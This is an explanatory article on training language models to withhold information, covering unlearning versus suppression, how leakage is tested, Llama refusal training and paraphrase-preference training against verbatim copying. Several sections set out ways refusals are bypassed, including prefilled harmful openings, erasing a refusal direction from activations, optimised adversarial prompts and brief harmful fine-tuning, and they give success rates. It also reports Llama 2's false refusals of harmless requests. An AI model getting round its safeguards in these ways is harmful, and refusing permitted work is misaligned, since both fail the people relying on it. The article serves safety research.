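# Adversarial Fine-Tuning to Keep Language Models from Reproducing Information

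## What it means to train a model to withhold information

Adversarial fine-tuning against reproduction trains a language model to stop giving out information it has already learned. Trainers write prompts designed to draw the information out, then reward the model for refusing, paraphrasing or changing the subject. Companies use similar training to make chat models decline dangerous requests, and researchers have tried related methods on copyrighted text, personal details and secrets they planted themselves. The training changes what the model outputs, but in many of the cases where someone has checked carefully, much of the information stayed in the model and reappeared after some other treatment.

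### Weights, training and memorisation

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the function computes. In pretraining, a developer starts with random weights and runs the function over an enormous body of text, adjusting the weights slightly each time to make the actual next token more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. A chat model is a base model fine-tuned to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.

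Training stores information through many small changes to the model's weights, not as separate labelled entries. If a passage recurs often, or is so odd that nothing else in the data would predict it, these changes can add up until the model reproduces it word for word, which is called verbatim recall. Models learn facts the same way, usually from many sentences with different wording. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard score for how far a model has memorised one training example. The score is the probability that a model trained on all the data gives the example's answer, minus the probability that a model trained on everything except that example gives it. The paper uses the example of a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". A model trained on the picture may well answer "chair", but a model trained without it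 never would, so the score is high. If a thousand other pages repeat a fact, the score for any one page is near zero, because the model would learn the fact without it.

A developer cannot open a model and delete an entry. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that a training set can work like a database, in that someone can search it and remove items. But once training has turned the data into weights, nobody can identify which weights hold a given example.

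### Suppression and removal

Suppression training is any fine-tuning that teaches a model to withhold chosen information. The model stops stating the information, but its weights still hold it, and the learned behavior can be quite shallow. Removal instead changes the model so that it is as if it had never learned the information.

The standard for removal is a model that never saw the data. Take the training set, drop the examples that the model should forget (the forget set), and train a new model from scratch on what remains (the retain set). An edit to the old model counts as removal if nobody could tell the result from this new one. Two training runs never produce identical weights, so the formal version that Triantafillou and colleagues quote compares probabilities. For every set R of possible models, it requires

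Pr[retrained model is in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[edited model is in R] + δ,

and the same with the two models swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the less the weights reveal about which procedure produced them.

A model that never saw the data may still answer some questions about it correctly, because it generalises or because the same fact appears elsewhere. Bogen and colleagues give the example of an image model retrained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman, which might still draw something close to him. Removing data therefore does not guarantee that a model will stop producing the information. A model that refuses every question on the subject does not meet the standard if a model retrained without the data would have made a reasonable guess.

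*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines the removal of a single fact without using a second model. For example, information about whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949 is completely removed if the final weights would be the same, apart from chance, whichever year were true. Formally, the mutual information between the final weights and the answer is zero. The definition only suits facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

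Both definitions concern the weights, but ordinary questions only sample the output. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) pretrained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the difference was close to zero. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only one. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The two copies behaved almost identically, but the first one's weights still retained the effects of its Korean pretraining, which even a perfect score on ordinary questions would not have revealed.

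### Instructions and filters

Two common safeguards look like suppression training to users but do not change the model's weights. One is prompting, in which the developer adds hidden text to every conversation telling the model to avoid a subject, or shows it examples of wrong answers to imitate. The other is filtering, in which a separate program reads the output and can block it before the user sees it.

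Prompt instructions and filters are cheap and easy to change. Bogen and colleagues describe prompt instructions as generally imprecise, and point out that a filter against Spiderman has to contain information about Spiderman, so the system as a whole still contains that information. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without either safeguard.

Prompt methods also seem to scale badly. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with twenty questions about each. One method put wrong answers in the prompt, and the other learned a short string of artificial input vectors. As the number of authors to forget grew, the model's similarity to one trained only on the remaining authors fell to almost nothing. For providers facing deletion requests under privacy law, Hutson, Whitney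 and Conrad, in *Forget Me Not?*, still recommend filters and prompts for day-to-day safety, but heavier removal methods for requests with legal weight.

### Four tests

Researchers look for withheld information in four main ways. Each catches things that the others miss.

In a direct-question test, the tester asks for the information plainly and counts the correct answers. A pass shows that people who ask in roughly the same way will not get the information, which may be enough for a product, but it shows very little else. Gupta and colleagues tested four fine-tuning methods, several of which scored above 0.91 out of 1 for resemblance to a model that had never trained on the authors to be forgotten. Under adversarial prompts, the four models leaked information in 72.8% to 84.3% of replies, compared with 87.5% for the unprotected model. These figures are rough because they cover forty questions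 about two authors, and the automated judge that scored the replies agreed with human checkers in only seven cases out of ten. Still, the fine-tuned models were much closer to the unprotected one than their first scores suggested.

**Adversarial prompts.** The tester rewords the question, gives the model a role to play, or uses another model to search for phrasings that work. Passing shows only that these particular prompts failed. In the same study, plain translations of the questions into seven languages produced only 2.95% leakage, which would have reassured a tester who tried nothing else. Deeb and Roger note that nobody can try every attack, and cite a model that resisted automated attacks well but failed against prompts written by people.

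A model can fail an unlearning test misleadingly, because the attack used in the test may supply the answers. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined attacks in which a computer search builds a long string of tokens to put before each question. One 100-token string could hold about 1,500 bits of information. The answers it supposedly drew out of the model, on a multiple-choice exam about hazardous biology, would fit into about 1,430 bits, so the string itself may have contained them. To test whether this could happen, they built a string using a model deliberately overtrained on the exam and gave it to an ordinary model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. A short question in natural language has much less room to carry answers, so a leak in reply to one is better evidence that the model still holds the information.

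Further fine-tuning covers two tests that are easy to confuse. In a relearning test, the tester fine-tunes the suppressed model on some of the withheld material, or similar material, and checks how much of the rest returns. In unrelated fine-tuning, the tester uses data that contains none of the withheld information.

A relearning test could teach the model the answers. Deeb and Roger avoided this by choosing facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unconnected events. They suppressed all of the facts, fine-tuned the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. For facts from pretraining, the suppressed models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. The questions were multiple choice, so guessing accounts for part of that figure, but most of the knowledge had clearly survived. Results were more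 mixed for invented birthdays that the model had learned in an earlier round of fine-tuning, where two of the three methods kept recovery under 35%. Tests on freshly taught facts may therefore make a method look more effective than it is.

Passing a relearning test does not prove that a model has lost the information. Deeb and Roger note that if training hid each fact in a different part of the network, uncovering some facts would not uncover the others. Fast relearning is a good sign that some information remains, but slow relearning could mean that the information was either removed or suppressed. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks learned an artificial grammar, and further training then suppressed some of its rules. The longer that further training ran, the longer the networks took to relearn those rules. They took longer to relearn the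 rules at the grammar's lowest level than a fresh network needed to learn them from scratch, because the suppression had to be undone first.

If a model recovers facts after extra fine-tuning, that doesn't always prove it had suppressed them. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had never seen TOFU on questions about some of its invented authors, and the model's accuracy rose on questions about the others because the benchmark has patterns that carry over. A fair comparison requires giving a retrained model the same extra fine-tuning and counting only what the edited model recovers beyond the retrained model's gains. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) applies this comparison to models of linked facts.

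When fine-tuning on unrelated data brings information back, it gives cleaner evidence that the model still had the information, since the new data did not supply it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) suppressed the names of invented authors, then brought them back by fine-tuning on questions with the same sentence pattern about different people ("What is the full name of the author born in…"). Fine-tuning on other questions about the same authors had much less effect, even though some of that text contained the names. In a model that had supposedly forgotten Harry Potter, meaningless filler text restored old answers about as well as passages about Harry Potter did. The form of the sentences seems to matter more than their topic.

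*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) partly explains why fine-tuning on other data can restore erased knowledge, using a simplified setting in which the knowledge consists of separate logical clauses. Erasing a clause moved the weights only slightly, and fine-tuning on other clauses moved them back along almost the same line. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) draws a parallel between language models and psychologists' long-standing distinction between what a person has stored and what they can currently recall. If a model still withholds the information after such fine-tuning, the suppression has survived that particular training, but other data might still undo it.

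**Probing** means looking for traces of the information by questioning the model in unusual ways or by reading its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Unusual questioning goes back at least to *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), which extracted more Harry Potter knowledge from a model trained to forget it than the developers' own evaluation suggested was there.

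Researchers usually examine activations with a linear probe, a very simple classifier. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained probes to tell whether a given text belonged to the forget set. The probes succeeded after every major unlearning method they tried, including where the standard scores indicated that unlearning had worked. However, the probes detected only membership, and showing that a model still distinguishes certain texts is far from recovering what they say.

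A probe's failure to find information in a model is weak evidence that the information was removed, because the probe measures only what the model computes for the test inputs. Deeb and Roger mention suppressed models from which adversarial prompts recovered plenty of information even though probes found little. When a probe does find information, the result needs to be compared with a baseline. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared how well three language models ranked right answers above wrong ones internally and in their visible output. The internal ranking was better by 40% on average. The study tested ordinary factual knowledge, so a gap between what a model holds and what it states does not prove that anyone trained it to withhold information.

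### The dispute over "unlearning"

Researchers call nearly all of this "machine unlearning", though some of them object to the term. *SoK*, a survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), sorts the methods by intention. Removal-intended methods are meant to undo the learning itself, mostly by gradient ascent, which reverses the ordinary training step on the forget set so that the correct continuation becomes less probable. Suppression-intended methods are meant to change the output, and may leave the information in the model. They include training the model to answer "I don't know", training it on plausible wrong answers, and the prompts and filters described above.

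Ren and colleagues draw this distinction but give good reasons to doubt that it holds in practice. They report that after gradient ascent, one model's activations for the "forgotten" authors formed a separate cluster from both the authors it was meant to retain and authors it had never seen. If the model had really forgotten them, their activations should have looked like those for the unseen authors. Placing a question about a forgotten author next to an ordinary question also spoiled the answer to the ordinary one. They interpret this as the model treating the forgotten material as a signal to respond as if it knew nothing, which is suppression whatever the designers intended.

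In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that "unlearning" should refer only to removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data, as judged against a model retrained without it. They list five other practices that are also called unlearning: lowering the probability of chosen outputs, scrambling internal representations, editing facts, training refusals, and intervening while the model runs. They object mainly to the evidence, because if a benchmark counts failed answers as forgetting, a model that refuses every question gets the highest score. They give the example of a developer who trains a model on someone else's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to undo it. The model could refuse every problem in that dataset and still keep all the skill it gained from it.

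Yoon and colleagues accept that it is often enough for a model not to answer, and ask only that people call this suppression. They also accept that hardly anyone can retrain a frontier model to get a reference for comparison. They say researchers who can't should name a substitute or make a weaker claim.

Triantafillou and colleagues also think the word "unlearning" covers too much, but they would divide its meaning in almost the opposite way. They use "untraining" for undoing the effect of particular examples, which Yoon and colleagues would call unlearning, and save "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour when the developer has only some examples of it. Untraining one chemistry page out of thousands may require no change to the model, while unlearning the chemistry would require a large one. Under both proposals, the standard of comparison is still a retrained model, so merely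 training a chat model to refuse is neither untraining nor unlearning.

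## How Llama chat models were trained to refuse

Refusal training is the form of suppression training that most users of chat models have encountered. Meta published unusually detailed accounts of how it trained two families of open-weight models to refuse, in *Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Both families are old by the standards of late 2026, but researchers still learn a lot from them because anyone can download a base model and its chat version and compare the two.

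Meta kept toxic text in Llama 2's pretraining data and used fine-tuning to suppress toxic output. It did so partly because a base model that has seen such text is more useful for tasks like detecting hate speech. Meta also observed that models trained on less heavily filtered text needed fewer examples in safety training. On ToxiGen, a benchmark of hateful language about groups of people, the largest base model (70 billion weights) produced toxic text 24.6% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the finished chat model. None of the fine-tuning steps aimed to remove what the base model had learned.

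### Adversarial prompts and safe answers

Meta asked annotators to write prompts that might get the model to give an unsafe answer. Each prompt combined a type of risk with a style of attack. The risks were crime, hateful or harmful behaviour, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine and law. The styles included false premises, misspellings, metaphors, role play and languages other than English.

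The annotator then wrote the answer the model should have given. Meta's guidelines instructed annotators to address any immediate safety concern first, then explain the risks, then give further information if possible, so a good answer often did more than refuse. In one published example, a user asked for a scam email requesting $10,000. An early version of the model wrote the email, while the final version declined, explained why, and suggested honest ways of communicating.

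More than 350 people also red teamed the models (made organised attempts to get them to misbehave), and Meta added their findings to the training data. Over several rounds, the number of successful attack prompts one person could write per hour against the smallest model fell from 1.8 to 0.45. The testers noticed that some early versions called a subject inappropriate but then supplied the content anyway. According to Meta, later versions no longer did this.

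For Llama 3, Meta added borderline prompts, which resemble adversarial ones but which the model should answer properly, such as a question about how to steal the spotlight from a friend. Meta also used language models to generate new attacks by varying old ones, and it wrote a guideline on the tone of refusals. Meta found that the quality of the safety examples mattered more than their number.

### Supervised fine-tuning

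In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the written answers. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss:

L_SFT(θ) = −E[ Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a prompt and y for the annotator's answer. The answer's t-th token is y_t, and y_<t is all the answer tokens before it. π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) is the probability the model assigns to y_t, given the prompt and the answer so far. Σ_t sums the logarithms of these probabilities over the whole answer, and E averages over the training examples. The loss falls as the annotators' answers become more probable. Meta computed the loss only on the answer tokens, so the model did not learn to write the adversarial prompts.

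The unsafe answer does not appear in this formula. It becomes less likely only because the probabilities at each position must sum to one. If "I" (as in "I cannot") becomes almost certain as the first token of the reply, every other first token becomes unlikely. The loss does not directly train what the model would write after a first token such as "Sure", because no training example for that prompt begins that way.

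Meta collected 27,540 supervised examples for helpfulness and safety combined. It stopped collecting safety examples after a few thousand because by then the model's own safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's.

### Preference training

In the next stage, annotators wrote an adversarial prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, and picked the safer one. In 18% of these comparisons, the preferred answer was safe and the other was not. Both answers were safe in 47% and unsafe in 35%.

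Meta used the choices to train a reward model, which is a copy of the language model altered to output a single score. Its basic loss is

L_R(φ) = −E[ log σ( r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l) ) ]

where φ stands for the reward model's weights, y_w for the chosen answer, y_l for the rejected one, and r_φ(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. Meta's version also required a wider gap where the annotator had a strong preference.

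Safety and helpfulness can conflict, so Meta trained a separate reward model for each. A clear explanation of how Ponzi schemes work scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to help someone sell cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. Training used the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

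Meta trained the chat model on these scores in two ways. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and the trainers fine-tune it on the one with the highest score. The later versions also used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the weights after each batch of answers. The objective was to maximise

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · D_KL( π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

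The first term is the average score r(x, y) of the model's own answers. In the second, π_ref is the model as it stood at the start of this stage, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the new model has drifted from it. The divergence is the average of log[π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the new model's answers, and it is zero if the two models agree exactly. The number β sets how strongly drift is penalized. Meta used 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. The penalty makes training more stable and makes the model less likely to settle on odd answers that the reward model scores too highly.

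This objective has a known exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. The formula helps to explain why refusal training can leave so much in place. Every answer that the starting model could give keeps some probability, however low its score. Suppose also that the reward model gave the same bad score to every answer beginning with a certain harmful sentence. All of those answers would become rarer by the same factor, so a model that had somehow written the sentence would continue exactly as it did before training. Real reward models are less uniform, since an answer that breaks off and refuses halfway would probably score better, and real training only approximates the solution. Still, nothing in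 the objective rewards forgetting.

For Llama 3, Meta used direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of PPO. Rafailov and colleagues had used the exact solution to express the reward through the model's own probabilities, which lets trainers learn from pairs of answers without scoring new ones. The loss is

L_DPO(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ) ]

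The symbols have the same meanings as before. The first ratio is the factor by which the chosen answer has become more probable since training began, and the second is the same factor for the rejected answer. At the start both ratios equal 1, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Each update makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and the pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order have the most influence.

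Unlike the supervised loss, the DPO loss depends directly on the probability of the unsafe answer. But it depends only on the answer's total log-probability, which is summed over its tokens. Making the first token of an unsafe answer 1,024 times less likely reduces the loss as much as halving the probability of each of the first ten tokens. The loss therefore does not favor the second change, even though it is more thorough.

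Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, with β set to 0.1. It found that DPO needed less computing power than PPO for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. It also added a small term that rewards the model for giving the chosen answer a high probability, because DPO can otherwise reduce its loss while making both the chosen and rejected answers less likely. The preference pairs for safety covered adversarial and borderline prompts, and they worked best when the two answers were very different.

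### Context distillation

Meta also used context distillation to improve Llama 2's answers to difficult adversarial prompts. The trainers put a safety instruction before the prompt, such as one calling the model a safe and responsible assistant, and saved the model's answer. They then fine-tuned the model to give that answer to the prompt without the instruction. The loss is the same as in supervised fine-tuning, but the target answer comes from the model instead of an annotator. After enough of this training, the model behaves as if the instruction were always present. Because the behaviour is in the weights, a person who downloads the model can't remove it by leaving out the instruction.

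Instructions written for a particular type of risk, with a template for the answer, raised safety scores more than general instructions did. But context distillation also made some good answers worse. When a user asked why people think they like fried chicken, the original answer gave several possible reasons, while the distilled answer was a lecture about making assumptions based on race. Meta therefore used the technique only on adversarial prompts, and kept a distilled answer only if the safety reward model scored it above the original. Meta's description of safety training for Llama 3 does not mention context distillation.

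### False refusals

To test how much safety data to use, Meta trained six versions of Llama 2 on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples and different shares of about 100,000 safety examples, from none to all of them. As the share increased, the average safety score rose and the most unsafe answers gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed level. Meta reported only scores from its own reward models, not the percentage of answers that were unsafe. The reward models had learned from the same kind of annotations as the chat models, so their scores tend to favor those models.

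The same experiment measured false refusals, which *Llama 2* defines as refusals of legitimate requests because of irrelevant safety concerns.

| Test prompts | Lowest false refusal rate | Highest false refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary helpfulness prompts | 0.006% (1 refusal) | 0.05% (8 refusals) |
| 210 borderline prompts | 15% | 27% |

Both rates rose as Meta added safety data. The borderline prompts were deliberately misleading, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet. The 27% rate is therefore far higher than an ordinary user would have experienced. The average helpfulness score did not reflect the problem because false refusals were so rare among ordinary prompts.

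Meta's examples suggest that the reward models caused some of these refusals. In one prompt, the user asked the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice. The version trained on half of the safety data played along. The version trained on all of it declined and objected to the word "abomination", which the user had applied to pineapple on pizza. The first answer was harmless, but the refusal received a higher safety score, 0.70 compared with 0.44. Its helpfulness score was 0.04, compared with 0.81 for the first answer.

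For Llama 3, Meta tracked unsafe answers and false refusals, and adjusted the mix of adversarial and borderline prompts to keep both low. Larger models were better at balancing the two. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter model to become comparably safe. Adding Llama Guard, a separate filter, reduced unsafe answers further but increased refusals. Meta's comparisons with other companies' models are hard to assess because Meta kept the test prompts private and did not name the competitors.

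More recent research suggests that the trade-off has a basis in how models represent refusals internally. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined eleven sets of refusals, including safety refusals and statements that the model lacks some ability, and found that the activations differed from one kind to another. Yet adjusting the activations to strengthen or weaken any one kind of refusal produced much the same trade-off between refusing and refusing too much. If that holds generally, developers can't eliminate false refusals just by weakening one internal signal, because they would also lose some of the refusals they wanted.

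### The first few tokens

Llama chat models tend to begin their refusals the same way. When Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave the smallest Llama 2 chat model 330 harmful instructions, 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they argue that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of these opening tokens, a result they call shallow safety alignment.

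The argument starts from a simple identity. If h is a harmful answer to prompt x, h_1 its first token and h_>1 the rest, then

π(h | x) = π(h_1 | x) · π(h_>1 | x, h_1)

Training can make the whole answer rare by reducing only the first factor.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model opens with a refusal in 10% of replies and begins a certain forbidden passage in the other 90%. Once it begins the passage, it completes it half the time, so the full passage appears in 0.90 × 0.5 = 45% of replies. Training then raises the chance of an opening refusal to 99%. The model now begins the passage in only 1% of replies, and the full passage appears in 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5% of replies, which is 90 times less often. But once the model begins the passage, it still has a one-half chance of completing it. Someone who asks once will almost certainly see a refusal, but over 100 replies the chance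 of seeing the full passage at least once is about 39%.

Qi and colleagues tested whether real models work like this. They first forced base models, which had no safety training, to start their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama 2 base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Google's Gemma, making them look almost as safe as models with safety training. The base models had already learned from pretraining that text beginning with an apology usually continues as a refusal.

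Next they compared the base and chat versions token by token on a set of harmful answers, using the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Then they began the Llama 2 chat model's replies with the opening tokens of a harmful answer. The model went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases when given five tokens and 57.0% when given forty, compared with close to zero when given none.

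They trace the pattern to the training data. Annotators don't naturally write answers that begin with harmful instructions and then turn into refusals, so the supervised fine-tuning data contains no such examples. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only what the chat model writes, and a chat model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening to penalise. Meta's own testers saw something similar in Llama 3, which often had difficulty recovering once it had started to give unsafe content in a gradually escalating conversation.

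### The refusal direction

Other researchers have looked for the change inside the model. A model's activations at a given point are a list of thousands of numbers, which one can treat as a position in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in that space is a combination of the numbers that can increase or decrease together.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared average activations for harmful and harmless requests in 13 open-weight chat models, including versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. In each model they found one direction that largely controlled refusal. Erasing it from the activations stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga. The erasure hardly changed scores on most general tests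 of knowledge and mathematics, though it slightly but consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

This is strong evidence that refusal training adds something fairly small and separable to what the model can already do. The evidence that one direction explains all refusals is weaker. With its refusal direction removed, the smallest Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of a standard set of requests when the prompt lacked Meta's default safety instruction, but only 22.6% when the prompt included it. Something other than that direction could evidently still produce safe answers. Arditi and colleagues also say they don't know what the direction represents, and that it might stand for "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

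According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found the same year that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model tricked into answering may still represent the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that internal signs of harmfulness become clearer the further a model gets into a harmful answer, although they show up well only at certain formatting tokens that the researchers insert. Training's effect on the output can therefore fade after the first few tokens even though the model still has the internal signal it would need to stop.

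These experiments are less conclusive about hidden information. Most of them score whether an answer is harmful, and a model can write a defamatory article without any secret knowledge. They show that the models could still comply, and much of what the models then wrote must have come from pretraining, but they don't test whether any particular fact survived intact. Memorised text, such as the books in Llama 3.1, is easier to check because a tester can compare it with the original word for word.

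### Later fine-tuning and recovery examples

A small amount of later fine-tuning can greatly weaken refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on a small set of harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within a few updates. The biggest changes were again in the first few tokens of its answers.

Fine-tuning on unrelated data also weakened refusals, though less severely and not in every model. The Llama 2 model gave harmful answers 23.4% of the time after training on conversation summaries and 15.4% after training on database queries. Training on school mathematics problems raised the rate to only 3.3%. Gemma's rate hardly changed with any of the three datasets.

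One possible explanation is that chat models learn to open ordinary answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the new examples go straight to the answer. The mismatch causes unusually large updates to the opening tokens, which may disrupt refusals. This fits the finding that most of the damage happened in the first ten updates. When the researchers started with smaller updates and increased them gradually, the rate after training on conversation summaries was only 3.8%. Yoon, Hong and colleagues likewise found that the form of new data could matter more than its topic in whether suppressed facts returned.

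If refusals fail because training never covers a bad start, an obvious remedy is to include bad starts. Qi and colleagues created 256 recovery examples, each consisting of a harmful prompt x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Half of the time the model trained on the refusal as usual. The other half, it first received up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and had to refuse from there. The loss was

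L(θ) = α · E[ −log π_θ(r | x, h_≤k) ] + (1 − α) · E[ −log π_θ(y′ | x′) ]

where h_≤k is the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and k = 0 gives an ordinary refusal example. In the second term, x′ is a harmless request and y′ is the original model's answer to it, which keeps ordinary behaviour from changing. The weight α, set to 0.2, balances the two.

The examples look strange, because the text switches to a refusal in the middle of a sentence, but they worked well against bad starts. These are the rates of harmful answers before and after the extra training:

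| Test of the Llama 2 chat model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised adversarial prompts | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Worst of many sampled replies | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| After fine-tuning on conversation summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| After fine-tuning on harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

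The model's win rate in a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The model also differed from its base version much further into harmful answers, so the suppression had become deeper. But it still gave harmful answers to more than half of the test prompts after a short fine-tuning run, so it had clearly kept the ability to produce them. The researchers had no access to Meta's training data, so they added the examples to a finished chat model. Including them from the beginning might work better.

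They also tried limiting how much later fine-tuning could change the first five tokens. This kept harmful answers to 4.6% after training on harmful examples, and the model could still learn most of what the harmless datasets taught. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could enforce this limit, but nobody can enforce it on someone who has downloaded the weights.

Newer work has used other methods to extend suppression further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages, which suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard DPO when summed over the whole answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average strength rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the study's scale. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds on the recovery examples by using reinforcement learning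 from bad starting points.

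## Rewarding a model for not copying its training text

Refusal is a poor defence against accidental copying. A request for a short story is harmless, and it is hard to predict whether the model will put a memorised paragraph in the story. Some researchers have therefore rewarded models for answering with something other than the memorised text.

### Preferring the paraphrase

The most direct example comes from Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, short for Paraphrase Preference Optimization. To find passages that a model had memorised, they gave it the first 64 tokens of each of a million documents from a filtered web crawl and had it write the next 32. They compared each continuation with the real one using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The 16,000 highest-scoring documents supplied the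 training passages, each 96 tokens long.

Llama 3.1 70B then paraphrased every passage at about the same length. In one passage from a hospital's job advertisement, "the simple aim of changing the world" became "a shared goal of making a profound impact".

The training uses the same DPO loss as Llama 3, with the same β of 0.1. The paraphrase is the chosen text and the original is the rejected one. Because the paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original, the training rewards only different wording, not the loss of any fact in the passage.

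Chen and colleagues applied this to two base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and to two stages of Tulu 3, a chat model built on Llama 3.1 8B. They tested for copying with passages they had not used in training. In the web and book tests, they gave the model the opening of a passage and counted its continuation as copied if it scored above 0.5 on ROUGE-L. For stories, poems and speeches, they measured the share of 11-word sequences that also occur in the Pile, a large public training corpus. To test quotation that a user wants, they gave the model the title of a public-domain book or poem and asked for its opening.

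These are the results for the Llama base model, in per cent:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Web text copied | Book text copied | 11-grams copied in creative writing | Quotations recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Gradient ascent on the test books | 28.2 | 0.4 | 16.9 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the paraphrases | 31.9 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| ParaPO with random passages | 24.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
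| ParaPO with memorised passages | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

Gradient ascent almost eliminated copying from the books used in training, but had little effect on copying in creative writing. ParaPO reduced copying in every test, even though its training data was only web text. Fine-tuning on the paraphrases alone reduced copying much less, probably because that loss doesn't include the original passages. ParaPO also needed passages the model had memorised. With random passages, copying from books fell only to 12.6%.

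The Llama model lost some general ability. Its score fell from 64.0 to 61.2 on a test of knowledge, from 58.0 to 53.5 on school mathematics and from 63.3 to 59.8 on reasoning. Qwen's mathematics and reasoning scores rose slightly, so the loss isn't inevitable. The ability to quote text on request suffered much more. Llama's recall almost disappeared, and Qwen's fell from 31.0% to 12.5%. The training pairs didn't distinguish requested quotations, such as a poem a user had asked for, from accidental copies.

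ParaPO seems to act later in the text than refusal training, which mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. In stories written by the earlier stage of Tulu 3, ParaPO cut the share of copied 11-grams from 19.8% to 7.3%, while the share of copied 5-grams stayed at about 98%. Chen and colleagues speculate that the model learns to depart from memorised text once it has reproduced a long stretch of it.

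The change also spread to text outside the training set. On 10,000 new web documents, the passages to which the original model gave the highest probability tended to lose the most. But rewarding a model for not copying text did little to change how often it copied plots and characters. In a story-writing test with Tulu 3, the share of stories that reused many characters from a known work went from 5.9% to 6.4%.

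Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune their models further to see whether the copying returned, or probe activations for the missing text. In their book test, they requested only 50 tokens at a time, which is too short to show whether a model could still recite a whole book.

### An instruction that turns copying on and off

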